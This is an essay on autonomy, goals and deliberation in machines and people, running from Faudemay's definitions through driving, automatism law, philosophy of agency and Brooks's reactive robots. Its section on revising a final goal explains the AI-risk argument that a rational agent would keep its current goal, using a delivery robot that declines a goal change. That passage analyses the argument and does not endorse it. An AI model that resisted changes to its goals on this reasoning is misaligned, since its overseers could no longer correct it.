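# Autonomous reflexive systems: acting on goals with and without deliberation

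## What reflexive, goal-governed and deliberative mean

An autonomous reflexive system is one whose present state depends partly on its own earlier states and whose actions depend on a set of goals. The vocabulary comes from Pascal Faudemay, who in a 2016 paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that could take on the full range of tasks people do) tried to separate some properties that usually occur together in humans, including being influenced by one's own past states, acting on goals, and deliberating. A person driving to work does all of these, at least some of the time. A driverless car is also influenced by its past states and acts on goals, but it is much harder to say whether it deliberates, or whether it would drive any better if it did. This raises the question of whether a system that acts on goals autonomously must also deliberate.

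Much of the difficulty comes from the words themselves. "Reflexive" sounds like "reflex" but means nearly the opposite. People ascribe goals to both thermostats and nations, and "autonomous" can describe a vacuum cleaner or a person who lives by their own principles.

### Faudemay's definitions

Definition 1 covers reflexivity. A system is reflexive if its state at a given moment depends on its own earlier state, together with its perceptions, its emotions and its actions. Faudemay writes this as

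$$S_t = H(W_{t-1}, P, E, A, S_{t-1}) \qquad (1)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the system at time $t$, and $S_{t-1}$ is its state one step earlier. $P$ stands for perceptions, $E$ for emotions and $A$ for actions, and $H$ is whatever function combines all of these into the new state. $W_{t-1}$ is most naturally read as the connection weights of a neural network as they stood one step earlier, since Faudemay had a neural network in mind and weights change as a network learns. (Nothing about cars turns on whether $W$ means that or the state of the surrounding world.)

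The important term is $S_{t-1}$. A street lamp that switches on when its light sensor goes dark is not reflexive because it has no such term. It behaves the same way at dusk whatever happened that morning.

Two further definitions bring in autonomy and deliberation. A reflexive system is autonomous if it has a set of actions that depend on a goal system, that is, on a set of goals with their priorities. Deliberation is the production of sentences that feed into the system's own later processing. (Faudemay hoped to get a degree of it by coupling two networks.)

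Any system that deliberates in Faudemay's sense also has the kind of dependence that Definition 1 describes, because its own sentences feed into its later processing, which makes its later states depend on its earlier ones. But a system can have this dependence without deliberating. Faudemay allowed for such systems and called them "r-complete" if they are embodied, mobile, autonomous and reflexive. He called systems that also deliberate "d-complete".

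He also remarked that an autonomous car may not need deliberation, but he was referring to a "non-reflexive autonomous system". By Faudemay's definitions, such a system cannot deliberate, so if the car can drive at all, it drives without deliberating. The remark does not settle whether a reflexive car would need to deliberate. Faudemay seems to have allowed for reflexive cars too, since elsewhere in the paper he mentions autonomous vehicles among the embodied systems that might be "fully reflexive", with a GPS position as one of their inputs.

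### How little it takes to be reflexive

Suppose a car keeps an estimate of the distance to the vehicle in front. Its radar is noisy, so the software blends each new reading with the estimate it already holds. Say the prior estimate is 30 m with a variance of 4 (variance measures uncertainty, here in square metres), and the radar now reads 28 m with a variance of 1. The filter computes a weight for the new reading, the gain:

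$$K = \frac{4}{4 + 1} = 0.8$$

It then moves the estimate that fraction of the way towards the reading:

$$30 + 0.8 \times (28 - 30) = 28.4 \text{ m}$$

The variance shrinks to $(1 - 0.8) \times 4 = 0.8$, and the next round starts from the new estimate and its variance. This is the standard Kalman filter for a single quantity. If the prior estimate had been 32 m instead of 30 m, the same radar reading would have produced an estimate of 28.8 m, so the new state depends on $S_{t-1}$ as well as on the perception.

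The other symbols, except $E$, also have counterparts. The radar reading is $P$. The car's own braking is $A$, since a filter of this kind normally uses it to predict how the gap will change before the next reading arrives. The constants that engineers put into the filter can stand in for $W$.

The clause on emotions refers simply to levels, which functions in Faudemay's design turn into biases, the constant terms that make an artificial neuron respond more or less readily. He cites work relating emotions to neurotransmitters, and says he aims to simulate some properties of human and animal cognition, not to build a "conscious" system. So $E$ is something like a global setting that changes how the system processes the same input. An engineer could give the filter a similar setting by having it treat the radar as less reliable in heavy rain. Raising the reading's variance from 1 to 4 lowers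 the gain to 0.5 and changes the estimate from 28.4 m to 29 m. This setting would do roughly what $E$ does in equation (1), though calling it an emotion would be a stretch.

So, emotions aside, a few lines of arithmetic satisfy Definition 1, and so does nearly any machine with a working memory. A car that tracks anything over time is reflexive in every respect except $E$, which makes a non-reflexive autonomous car hard to find. The definitions alone aren't enough to tell whether the remark about cars holds for the driverless cars now on the road, because that depends on how those cars work.

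### Reflexive, reflex, reactive, reflective

A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus, like the knee jerk. "Reactive" is a broader term. A reactive system maps its current situation straight to an action, without comparing possible futures when it acts. Neither "reflex" nor "reactive" is the opposite of "reflexive". A car that brakes whenever its filtered distance falls below 10 m is reactive because it compares no futures, and it is also reflexive because the filtered distance depends on earlier readings.

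"Reflective" is the word most easily confused with "reflexive", but it means much more. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, describe reflection as a higher-level process in which an agent uses models of itself and of others to put its own decision-making in context. They say explicitly that a feedback loop is not enough. Their example is the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that improve by competing, one producing fakes and the other trying to spot them. This system contains feedback, but it is "flat" because the loop never operates on a model of the system itself. The distance filter is also flat, because its loop concerns a gap on the road and includes no model of the filter.

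There are many grades between the filter and full reflection. Lewis and Sarkadi count a smartphone's internal parameter for whether its charging port is wet as a self-model, though a trivial one. A phone that learns its own typical charging pattern, and adjusts as the battery ages, has a slightly better one. The simplest agent they would call reflective has models of itself and others, uses them to predict the results of actions it is about to take, and can block at least some of those actions. More advanced agents in their scheme learn new models of themselves, propose several ways of proceeding, or recast their existing models in new forms. "It keeps track of itself" could describe any of these systems, so the description is not very informative unless it specifies what the system tracks.

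### Having a goal and serving one

Almost any useful device behaves as if it had a goal, but a goal-governed system acts on an internal representation of one. A system that merely produces useful effects is goal-serving. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, reserves "goal" for an objective that the system represents and that regulates what it does. He uses "function" for an effect that explains why a behaviour or feature persists, whether or not the system represents that effect. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) define a goal as an internal, anticipatory representation of a state of the world, whose function is to steer behaviour towards bringing that state about.

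Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, uses a thermostat to distinguish goals from pseudo-goals. The set-point is a real goal in the cybernetic sense, because the device holds a value, say 20 degrees, compares it with the thermometer reading, and turns on the boiler when the room is too cold. The engineers also designed the heating system to waste as little fuel as possible, and it does save fuel, but this is a pseudo-goal because no part of the control cycle represents fuel consumption or checks it against a target. A rough way to tell the two apart is to check whether the system holds a target that can be changed. Turning the dial to 22 makes the system heat the room to 22 degrees, but making it more fuel-efficient means rebuilding it.

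A route planner is goal-governed in a richer way. It holds a destination, searches the road network, compares predicted travel times and picks a route. If the destination changes, so do the steps that follow. It may also have pseudo-goals. For example, it can help clear a traffic jam by sending drivers around it, although none of its variables represents the state of the city's traffic. *System and agents*, a page of University of Oxford course material, draws a similar contrast between a robot vacuum cleaner and an autonomous car. The vacuum cleaner's simple movements end up cleaning the room although its program contains no goal, while the car has to use a goal that someone has given it to choose between turning, accelerating and waiting.

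The thermostat represents a goal, its set-point, but doesn't compare possible futures. It has one response to a cold room and makes it. So acting on a represented goal doesn't by itself require even wordless planning, and a system can be both goal-governed and reactive. Many people would object that a set-point is too simple to count as a goal. They would then need to say what else a goal requires, and if their answer is deliberation, they have assumed that a system can't act on goals without deliberating.

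The distinction is harder to make in systems that learn. Castelfranchi's pseudo-goals can come from learning as well as from a designer or evolution. A network trained to drive with penalties for collisions may avoid them because it represents them as something to avoid, or because training has left it with habits that happen to avoid them. Watching it drive won't necessarily show which. Castelfranchi thinks the same confusion affects theories of people. On his account, particular goals such as esteem, power or love move us. We often choose as if we were maximising our expected utility, but that is just how the machinery that handles those goals works.

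A system can represent a future result without having it as a goal. In what Castelfranchi calls an anticipatory classifier, a condition triggers an action together with an expectation of its result. For example, a driver presses the brake and expects the car to slow down. If it does, the link between condition and action grows stronger, and if it doesn't, the action has failed. Either way, the condition, not the expectation, selected the action. A goal-governed system instead starts from the goal, compares it with the world, and looks for something to do only if the two differ.

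The same act can also be deliberate at one time and automatic at another. Castelfranchi notes that stopping at a red light is a real decision for a learner but becomes automatic with practice, and the original purpose stays in the background. If an ambulance then comes up behind with its siren on, the habit no longer fits and the driver has to decide again. Deliberate acts also rely on automatic ones: someone who intends to open a door does not separately intend each bend of the fingers. Calling a driver or a machine goal-governed therefore makes sense only for a particular action, described at a particular level of detail.

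### Planning, words, and thinking about oneself

Lewis and Sarkadi treat deliberation as a process for thinking out decisions. Faudemay's definition is much narrower because it requires sentences. A car that works out the consequences of braking and of changing lane without forming sentences deliberates by Lewis and Sarkadi's definition but not by Faudemay's. People who disagree about whether driverless cars deliberate may simply be using different definitions. It is easier to use more specific terms than "deliberation" alone.

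Planning means comparing the predicted results of possible actions before choosing one. A system can do this in words or entirely with numbers. Suppose the car from the filter example is 28.4 m behind a lorry that is slowing down. The car predicts where it will be in three seconds if it brakes and where it will be if it changes lane, then takes whichever option leaves more room.

Faudemay's notion of verbal deliberation requires a system to produce a sentence and feed it into the computation that chooses its next action. A car that chooses to brake and then shows "slowing for lorry" on the passenger's screen, without using the sentence any further, meets only the first condition. If the sentence does enter that computation, the car has deliberated verbally, even if the sentence makes no difference to the choice. Verbal deliberation can also happen without planning, as when a system writes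 "the light is red, so stop" and then stops without comparing alternatives.

Self-directed deliberation is planning or verbal deliberation about the system's own states, commitments or goals. Lewis and Sarkadi give the example of an agent asking "am I stuck?" or whether a different reward function would serve its higher-level goals better. They also describe an adult playing chess with a child. The adult is doing ordinary planning when working out the next move, but is deliberating about their own goal when deciding whether to play to win or steer towards a game the child will learn more from.

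The boundary between deliberation and reflection is blurry. A car that predicts its own position in three seconds is, in some sense, thinking about itself. But if it makes that prediction to decide how to respond to a lorry, it represents itself only as one more moving object. If it were assessing whether its radar was still trustworthy, or whether to give up on the trip, it would be reasoning about itself. Lewis and Sarkadi support this distinction, since on their account an agent can deliberate without representing itself in the way that reflection requires.

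*Towards a Formal Model of Recursive Self-Reflection* (Jantsch, 2019) sketches a system that can turn its attention to any of its own parts, then assess, simulate and summarise them. It can apply this whole process to itself again, limited only by its resources. Jantsch also reports that after more than ten years of work there was no consensus on what "self-awareness" should include, and that researchers disagreed about how much better a self-aware system does than a very similar one without self-awareness.

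### Two senses of autonomy

In engineering, a system is autonomous if it can do a task in a changing environment without human intervention, which is called operational autonomy. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gives a well-known version, credited to Castelfranchi, in which an agent works without direct intervention from people or other systems and has some control over its actions and internal state. Neither definition specifies where the system's goals come from.

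Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, argues that autonomy is always from something, in some context, and with respect to some goal. A thermostat has a little autonomy from its environment, because a reading of 20 degrees leads to heating if the set-point is 22 but not if it is 18, but it has none from whoever turns the dial. Castelfranchi separates "executive" autonomy, the freedom to decide how to carry out a goal, from "motivational" autonomy, having goals of one's own, and regards only the second as complete. A driverless taxi has plenty of executive autonomy but lacks motivational autonomy, because the passenger chooses the destination.

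Philosophers often mean something stronger still, which can be called self-government. This is acting on goals that one has examined and endorsed, or could have. Having goals of one's own isn't enough. Castelfranchi lists inborn and learned goals among the possible kinds, and an animal can act on those all its life without asking whether they are worth having.

Whether autonomy requires deliberation depends on which of the two senses is meant. If autonomy means self-government, some capacity for self-directed deliberation seems close to part of the definition, because examining a goal is a way of deliberating about it (though "could have" leaves open how often anyone has to do it). If autonomy means operating without intervention, whether it requires deliberation is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from one task to another.

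### Four questions for any case

We can ask three things about any system that acts on goals by itself. The first is whether it tracks its own state. Because a filter easily satisfies Definition 1, a useful answer must specify which state, such as a distance on the road, the health of a sensor, or a commitment the system has made. The second is whether it represents goals and, if so, where in the system they are and what happens when somebody changes them. The third is which kind of deliberation, if any, it performs while acting.

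What the system would lose without that deliberation depends on its job. The route planner, for example, could look up routes in a table instead of planning them when asked. A town with 1,000 junctions has 999,000 ordered pairs of start and destination, and someone could compute and store the best route for each pair in advance. On an ordinary day, users would notice no difference. But when a road closed, every stored route along it would be wrong until someone recomputed the table.

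## Inattentive drivers and what philosophers require of autonomy

Many drivers have reached their destination remembering almost nothing of the trip. They must have stayed in lane, slowed for bends and stopped at red lights, apparently without thinking about any of it. If so, people regularly carry out a dangerous task without deliberating. Philosophers, psychologists and at least one English court have had to decide what such a driver lacks.

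### Armstrong's driver

The philosopher D. M. Armstrong made this experience a standard example in the philosophy of mind. Stoljar's *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness* traces it to a passage in Armstrong's 1968 book *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* about driving very long distances in monotonous conditions. The driver "comes to" and realises that many miles have passed without any consciousness of driving, although the driver has evidently been steering, changing gear and braking. In his writings of the 1980s, Armstrong made this person a long-distance truck driver.

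Armstrong thought that the driver, before coming to, saw the road but lacked introspective awareness of his own state of mind, so he was not aware of seeing it. Stoljar objects that the driver was also paying no attention to the road or the gears, so the example can't show that the lack of introspection is what matters.

Armstrong also explained why driving can go on without introspection when, in his view, some other activities cannot. People have to keep track of what they are acting on, which is the physical world when they drive and their own thoughts when they pursue a purpose in thought. A person multiplying in their head needs to know what stage they have reached, and so does a person choosing between two routes to the pub by imagining each in turn. If Armstrong is right, planning in the imagination always involves some self-awareness, even though following a road does not.

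This probably overstates what planning requires. To multiply 17 by 6, one works out that 7 times 6 is 42, keeps the 2 and carries the 4. The 4 has to be available at the next step, but nothing has to represent that somebody is thinking of it. A pocket calculator can hold a carried digit without any model of itself. So the calculation requires only that later states depend on earlier ones, which is reflexivity in Faudemay's sense. Stoljar also rejects Armstrong's argument, because he thinks it confuses two readings of the claim that a purpose is a mental cause sensitive to information.

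The driver still looks like a good example of acting on a goal without deliberating about it, but we should be careful with the evidence because it comes from memory. A driver who was aware of every bend and then forgot them all would give the same report on arrival. Osborn and Blackmore (2006), in *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, collected accounts by questionnaire and found that the experience happens mostly to experienced drivers on familiar routes, often while listening to music or talking. They question whether "action without consciousness" is the right description.

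An inattentive driver may still be planning without noticing it. The driver's brain might compare the predicted results of braking and coasting, much as a route planner compares travel times without forming a sentence. The driver may also be deliberating in words about something else, such as dinner. So at most the example shows that people can drive without verbal deliberation about driving.

### Twenty sessions on the same road

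Charlton and Starkey (2012), in *Does Familiarity breed inattention?*, tried to produce this state in a laboratory. They paid 29 people to drive the same simulated road repeatedly over three months, and 24 of them completed all 20 sessions. Participants sat in a complete BMW facing a wide projected view of the road, a 24 km stretch modelled on a rural highway in New Zealand. They had to sound the horn and say what they had seen whenever they noticed anything interesting, unusual or hazardous, or whenever they saw a Volkswagen Beetle. Another 30 people drove parts of the road in a single session.

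By the fifth or sixth session, drivers began to volunteer that they were "zoning out" or "going on autopilot". They rated the drive as easier and easier until about the seventh session. When the experimenters changed the scenery and removed the landmarks but kept the shape of the road the same, drivers rated the drive as hard as they had at the start, or harder. So the drive seems to have become easy partly because drivers were used to how this particular road looked, and not just because they had practiced the steering movements.

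Practice made the drivers better at some things. In three of the sessions, the experimenters altered the road without warning. When they removed the centreline for 160 m, 83% of drivers reported it in session 3 and 92% in session 19. For a missing edge line, the figure rose from 48% to 83%. The drivers also spotted the Beetles from further away, at an average of about 44 m in session 5 and nearly 200 m on the second drive of session 10. The Beetles were oncoming, so if both cars were doing 100 km/h, the drivers' notice increased from less than one second to about three and a half.

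But the drivers got worse at noticing new signs. In session 3, 41% noticed a new horse-and-rider warning sign. In session 12, 35% noticed a new sign warning of children, and in session 19 only 21% noticed a new pedestrian sign. The fall might partly reflect differences in how visible the signs were, but 63% of the people who drove the road only once reported the pedestrian sign, three times the rate among the practised drivers. Nobody noticed that a large farm silo had vanished. When a direction sign changed from English to German, only one practised driver reported it in session 12 and one in session 19.

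Missing a road sign can do harm. Charlton and Starkey describe an earlier experiment by Martens and Fox (2007), in which five days of practice improved people's memory for the signs along a route. On the last day, the experimenters replaced a priority sign with a give-way sign, and people became worse at recognising it.

Charlton and Starkey explain this pattern with what they call the Tandem Model. In this model, an unconscious monitoring process continually compares the scene with stored patterns from past driving, and a conscious operating process takes over when something doesn't match. Practice broadens the stored patterns, so fewer things count as a mismatch. Lane markings matter to steering at every moment, so the monitoring process becomes very sensitive to them, but drivers get no comparable practice with rare warning signs.

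The experiment supports a weaker claim than the model's. Charlton and Starkey counted what drivers reported, and a driver on a nineteenth visit might see a sign and not bother to sound the horn. They also didn't measure awareness from moment to moment, so they could only infer that drivers were on autopilot when they spotted the missing lines. They told drivers at every session to look out for Beetles, which makes this a poor example of what drivers pick up without trying. They offer inattention as a reason why people crash mostly near home, but people also do much of their driving there.

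Still, the results suggest a plausible pattern in which the practised driver did well with the information that steering constantly uses, and worse with the information that should sometimes make a driver change what they are doing. The trade magazine Commercial Motor reported a similar problem in lorry drivers. According to Denver Daniels, a psychologist at Exeter University, some drivers on a regular morning run learned to move into the second lane at a certain point to avoid joining traffic. On the same route at 2 a.m., they moved over there even though the road was empty.

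In the morning this lane change looks goal-governed, but the driver also makes it on an empty road, which suggests that the place triggers it. The driver may still be acting on the goal of reaching the depot, while the lane change has become a habit that serves a goal on most days without being governed by one.

### Reduced awareness and loss of control

An English court faced a practical version of the same problem in *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*. A lorry driver had steered onto the hard shoulder of a motorway and crashed, killing two people. The student summary *A-G Ref (No 2 of 1992)* says he hit parked cars, while Digestible Notes' *Automatism cases* mentions a stationary white van. Digestible Notes adds that he had driven for six of the previous 12 hours and covered 343 miles, and that the tyre marks showed he had braked only at the last minute.

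His defence was automatism. In English law, a person who was not in control of their own body is not guilty of any offence, unless they were to blame for getting into that state. The standard examples are a driver whom a stone knocks unconscious, or one who loses control because a swarm of bees attacks. The lorry driver claimed to have been "driving without awareness", a condition that the repetitive sight of a long, straight, flat road had brought on. The trial judge let the jury consider this defence and the jury acquitted him. The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal whether such a condition could support the defence at all. (A reference of this kind settles the law for later cases and leaves the acquittal in place.)

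The court held that it could not. According to a law report in The Independent of the judgment of 27 May 1993, the condition was a trance-like state with reduced or imperfect awareness, but it didn't totally destroy voluntary control. Lord Taylor, the Lord Chief Justice, ruled that "impaired, reduced or partial control is not enough." He relied on a concession by the driver's own expert witness, Professor Brown, that someone driving without awareness can still steer, and will usually react and return to full awareness when something significant appears.

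So the court treated awareness and control as separate. The driver may have had very little awareness of what he was doing, but he couldn't have kept a lorry on a motorway for mile after mile without controlling it. The simulator results support this, since the practised drivers were, if anything, more sensitive to the lines that guide steering. But Professor Brown's concession covered only what usually happens, and in this case the driver reacted too late and two people died.

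Even occasional control can defeat the defence. LawTeacher's *Automatism Cases* (2018) describes *Broome v Perkins*, in which a diabetic man drove erratically while his blood sugar was very low. He was guilty of careless driving because there was evidence that he had consciously controlled the car at times, for instance by veering away from other vehicles.

Sleep is different. In the Bermuda appeal *Levince Roberts v Fiona Miller*, Subair Williams (2020) considered a man who fell asleep driving home from a shift of nearly 12 hours and hit a motorcyclist. The judge accepted that what a person does while asleep is not voluntary. Courts instead consider whether, in the minutes before, the driver knew he was drowsy, whether a careful driver would have seen the danger, and whether he passed up a reasonable chance to stop. She cited the English judge Lord Goddard: "If a driver finds that he is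 getting sleepy he must stop."

That rule demands something that steering does not. To follow it, the driver has to keep track of their own condition and decide whether to go on, which is self-directed deliberation in a simple form. Roberts did in fact deliberate. He testified that when he started nodding off he decided to make for a beach car park and rest there, because he didn't want the trouble of stopping on the main road. He crashed before he got there. So a driver can steer without thinking about themselves, but the law expects them to notice when they are no longer fit to steer. (Nothing here shows that the noticing has to happen in words. A drowsiness alarm could do part of the job.)

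The 1992 ruling was about when to excuse someone for a death, and it would be a mistake to read a theory of action into it. Policy probably influenced the answer, because drivers who could escape liability by showing that their minds had wandered would have little reason to stay alert. English law also varies in how much loss of control it requires. A diabetic who loses awareness from not taking insulin can plead insanity even if he kept some control of his movements, but one who loses awareness from taking it must have lost control completely to plead automatism.

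Yeo (2001), in *Putting Voluntariness Back into Automatism*, argues that courts have confused the matter by defining involuntary acts in terms of unconsciousness, deliberation and intention. He would define them as acts that a person is totally unable to contain. The lorry driver's defence would presumably fail under that definition too. In 2013 the Law Commission, a public body that reviews English law, provisionally proposed reforms based on lack of capacity, but its *Insanity and Automatism* web page lists the work as paused.

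### Why not every act can begin with deliberation

An obvious way to defend the importance of deliberation against these examples is to say that all the drivers deliberated earlier. The lorry driver presumably chose his route before setting off, and years before that he learned to drive by thinking hard about mirrors and gears. Perhaps an action counts as done for a reason only because it results from some deliberation, present or past.

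A regress argument shows that this can't be true of every action. Gilbert Ryle gave a well-known version in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he attacked the idea that to act intelligently is always to consider some propositions first and then do what they recommend. Considering propositions, he pointed out, is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed an argument of this kind for reasons in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012). In outline, it goes like this:

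1. Suppose that nobody can act for a reason without first deliberating about that act.
2. Deliberating is also something people do. They raise a question, call considerations to mind, and at some point stop.
3. They do it for reasons, for example because the choice matters and there is time to think.
4. By the first step, they must therefore have deliberated about whether and how to deliberate.
5. That earlier deliberation was also done for reasons, so it needed a still earlier one, and so on without end.

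Nobody could ever get started. Since people do act for reasons, the supposition in the first step is false.

This regress would be a problem even if it took little time. Suppose a driver spends two seconds deciding whether to leave the motorway, one second before that deciding to think about it, half a second before that on the prior decision, and so on. The infinite series adds up to only four seconds, but it has no first member, so there is no point at which the driver begins.

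Deliberation sometimes simply happens to us, as when a road sign sets off a train of thought. But people also choose to think something over, or decide that they have thought about it enough, and these choices can be sensible or foolish. This is a problem for anyone who tries to stop the regress at step 3 by holding that deliberation always just happens to us. They have also accepted that something other than deliberation starts it.

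Another way out is to let one deliberation cover many later acts. A learner might decide to always think carefully before overtaking, and that decision would give the reason for every later pause to think. This shortens the series, but the learner also made the original decision for a reason.

A more promising option is to require only that the agent *could* have deliberated. The lorry driver wasn't thinking about his lane, but if someone had asked, he could have explained why he was in it. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that appealing to merely possible deliberation also leads to regresses and related problems. A simpler worry is that if the driver's explanation would have been correct, he was presumably already responding to the reason he would have given. His ability to explain himself is then evidence that he acted for a reason, but it isn't what made his action one done for a reason.

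Arpaly and Schroeder see deliberation as a tool that improves people's existing ability to respond to reasons. This fits the drivers quite well, since someone who can steer without thinking may still steer better, or choose a better route, by stopping to think.

The regress argument seems sound, but it proves only that *some* acts done for reasons don't follow deliberation. It doesn't establish which ones, or whether a creature that never deliberates could act for reasons at all, since every person in these examples deliberates at other times.

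The regress argument also doesn't rule out the view that every goal-governed act involves some automatic, wordless planning. The regress arises because people have reasons for choosing to deliberate. A route planner, however, compares travel times automatically when someone enters a destination, so there is no earlier choice to explain. Only examples of systems that act on goals without planning could refute the view that planning is always required.

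### Stepping back from one's desires

Many philosophers would accept all of this but deny that acting on a goal is enough for autonomy. They take autonomy to mean self-government, which concerns an agent's relation to its own goals.

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) contrasts two drug addicts. Both want the drug, and both may also want to stay off it. The unwilling addict wants his desire to stay off the drug to determine what he does, while the other has no preference about which of his desires does. Frankfurt calls such an agent a wanton, and counts animals and very young children as wantons too.

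Frankfurt's condition for self-government depends on what attitudes an agent has, not on how much thinking went into them. He says explicitly that a wanton may reason and deliberate about how to get what it wants. It could compare dealers, plan a route and talk itself through each step, but this doesn't make it self-governing on his account if none of it concerns which desires to act on. A person can also take sides among their desires without deliberating.

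Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) gives reflection a larger role. In her account, a self-conscious agent can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. The agent answers by consulting what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which one values oneself, such as being a parent or a citizen. Suppose a driver is late and feels an urge to overtake on a blind bend. Frankfurt would ask whether she wants that urge to determine what she does, while Korsgaard would ask whether she can endorse acting on it, given, say, that she is a mother with her children in the back.

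Neither account requires her to do this at every bend. Mostly, she just needs to be able to. So having his mind elsewhere doesn't make Armstrong's driver a wanton, and he could be fully self-governing while on autopilot. Wheeler makes a similar point in *Autonomy*, drawing on Daniel Dennett. When something is about to hit you, it is sensible to let a fast, purely reactive response take over, and an autonomous agent would want to work that way.

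Wheeler also shows how self-government might come in degrees. He starts from three aspects of control that Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, considers crucial to autonomy: how far an agent's experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms organised themselves, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. An agent can score high on one and low on another. Wheeler thinks that even an agent that scores high on all three may not be fully autonomous, because it must also be able to form its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. He regards self-driving cars as autonomous only in the milder sense that people hand over significant control to them within some domain.

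In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson questioned why reflecting on one's desires should have this special authority, since a desire about a desire is still just a desire. If the unwilling addict's wish to stay clean doesn't represent what he really wants merely because he has it, it is hard to see how a second wish, that the first should win, could do so. Adding a third wish about the second only repeats the problem. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to a desire. But then the authority comes from the commitment, and it's unclear why a person couldn't commit to a first-order desire directly.

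Hilary Kornblith's *On Reflection* (2012) raises a related objection. If we can't trust our desires and beliefs until we have examined them, we also can't trust the attitudes we use to examine them until we have examined those too. Reflection is a psychological process and can go wrong like the others.

Arpaly's favourite case is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Whenever Huck thinks it over, he concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, and he considers himself wicked for not doing so. Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to a good reason, Jim's humanity, which he fails to recognise when he deliberates. He acts better than he would by doing what he endorses on reflection.

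A defender of Korsgaard can reply that Huck does the right thing without governing himself. That reply is coherent, but the defender must then accept that a person can respond well to reasons without being self-governing. The critics show convincingly that reflection doesn't guarantee better action, but they don't show that a creature that can't question its goals would be self-governing. The people in their examples can all question their goals.

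### Revising a final goal

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig sets a different condition for full autonomy. In his view, an agent is fully autonomous if it can choose its own final goal, meaning a goal it doesn't pursue for the sake of anything else. An agent whose final goal is permanently fixed lacks full autonomy, however skilfully it pursues that goal. Totschnig argues that artificial agents could in principle meet this condition, but he doesn't claim that anyone can build such an agent today.

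Many writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, have argued that a rational agent would not change its final goal, because it would have to judge the change by the goal it has now.

Suppose a delivery robot's only final goal is to make as many deliveries as possible. It considers replacing this with the goal of keeping the streets quiet at night. It predicts that it will make 100 deliveries next month if it keeps its goal and 10 if it changes it. Since it currently cares only about deliveries, it compares 100 with 10 and keeps the goal. Perhaps the change would raise the number of quiet nights from 5 to 28. By the new goal, that would be an excellent result, but the robot doesn't have the new goal yet, so quiet nights count for nothing. In symbols, an agent with goal $g$ picks its next goal by

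$$g_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{g'} \; U_g(\text{what happens if it adopts } g')$$

where $U_g$ scores outcomes by the present goal. The candidate $g'$ affects what will happen, but it has no influence on the scoring.

The conclusion depends on the predictions. If the city were about to ban every robot that didn't put quiet first, keeping the goal might lead to 0 deliveries, while changing it might lead to 60. The robot would then change its goal, but it would do so for the sake of deliveries, which is hardly what Totschnig means by giving oneself a goal.

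Totschnig finds inconclusive the objection that people change their final goals, for example when someone gives up a political cause to devote themselves to their family. Defenders of the argument can answer that people never had a single well-defined final goal, only a jumble of instincts and social influences that pull in different directions.

Totschnig's main reply challenges the assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world. He begins with what a goal means. The robot needs some idea of what counts as a delivery. Suppose it first counts every parcel it leaves at the right address, which gives it 100. It later learns that 30 of those houses are empty, and comes to think that a parcel nobody receives hasn't been delivered. Its count falls to 70, and it starts to avoid those houses. It never considered and approved a change of goal, so it never made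 the comparison of 100 with 10. Totschnig argues that more precise wording wouldn't fully prevent this, because technical terms also depend on theories that can turn out to be wrong.

The second part concerns whether the agent regards its goal as valid. Totschnig thinks a general intelligence would understand that a goal's validity depends on some value or principle behind it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed justified by values it recognised, and would drop arbitrary ones.

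The first part is more convincing, but it may not amount to self-government. An agent whose idea of a delivery changes as it learns has not necessarily examined or endorsed its goal. Totschnig does count such reinterpretation as full autonomy, arguing that the agent itself then determines what its goal means in practice. Defenders of the argument can reply that the robot is still pursuing deliveries, with a better understanding of what they are.

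The second part faces a harder problem. A robot might understand that nothing justifies maximising deliveries and still have no motive to stop. For a pure delivery-maximiser, this would be one more fact, relevant only if it affected the number of deliveries. Totschnig's argument therefore works only if recognising that a goal is groundless weakens an agent's commitment to it. That may be true of people, and perhaps of any agent that adopted its goals by reasoning about values. It's much less clear that it must be true of every agent intelligent enough to understand that its goal is groundless.

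Both sides describe an agent that can represent its own goal and consider what would happen if it had another. The delivery-maximiser in the example engages in self-directed deliberation when it decides to keep its goal. A simpler robot might plan every route without ever considering "replace my goal" as a possible action. Its goal would also stay the same, but only because nothing in the robot could change it. Totschnig puts self-driving cars in roughly this position, since they can't learn about anything outside road traffic that might lead them to reconsider the goal of driving safely from one place to another.

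## Robots that react without planning

Until the mid-1980s, most AI researchers assumed that a robot should plan before it acts. The robot would hold a description of its surroundings and search through possible sequences of actions until it found one that led to its goal. This was slow, and the world could change during the search, so several researchers tried to build robots that didn't plan. These robots are a better test of whether a system can act on goals without deliberation than the inattentive driver is, because a driver's brain might be planning without anyone noticing, while researchers can inspect a robot's wiring.

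### A six-legged robot that follows people

In *A Robot that Walks*, Brooks (1989) described one of the best-known examples, a six-legged robot about 35 cm long, later known as Genghis. It had about one kilobyte of working memory. Its controller was a network of 57 very simple machines, each with timers, a short list of possible states and registers for holding numbers. They sent each other messages of at most eight bits. Brooks added them in eight stages without changing any earlier wiring, and the robot worked after each stage.

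| Stage | What it senses | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The position last commanded for each leg | Holds the legs in a stance |
| Walking | Which legs are up, and how far forward each one is | Lifts legs in sequence, swings raised legs forward and pushes the others back |
| Force balancing | The load on a leg as it comes down | Eases off if the load is too high |
| Leg lifting | Resistance as a leg swings forward | Lifts that leg higher on the next step |
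| Whiskers | Contact with two front whiskers | Lifts the front legs higher on the next step |
| Pitch stabilisation | Steep forward or backward tilt | Stops force balancing from making the tilt worse |
| Prowling | Infrared signs of movement ahead | Lets the robot walk only when something is moving nearby |
| Steered prowling | The direction of that movement | Shortens the backward stroke of the legs on that side, which turns the robot towards it |

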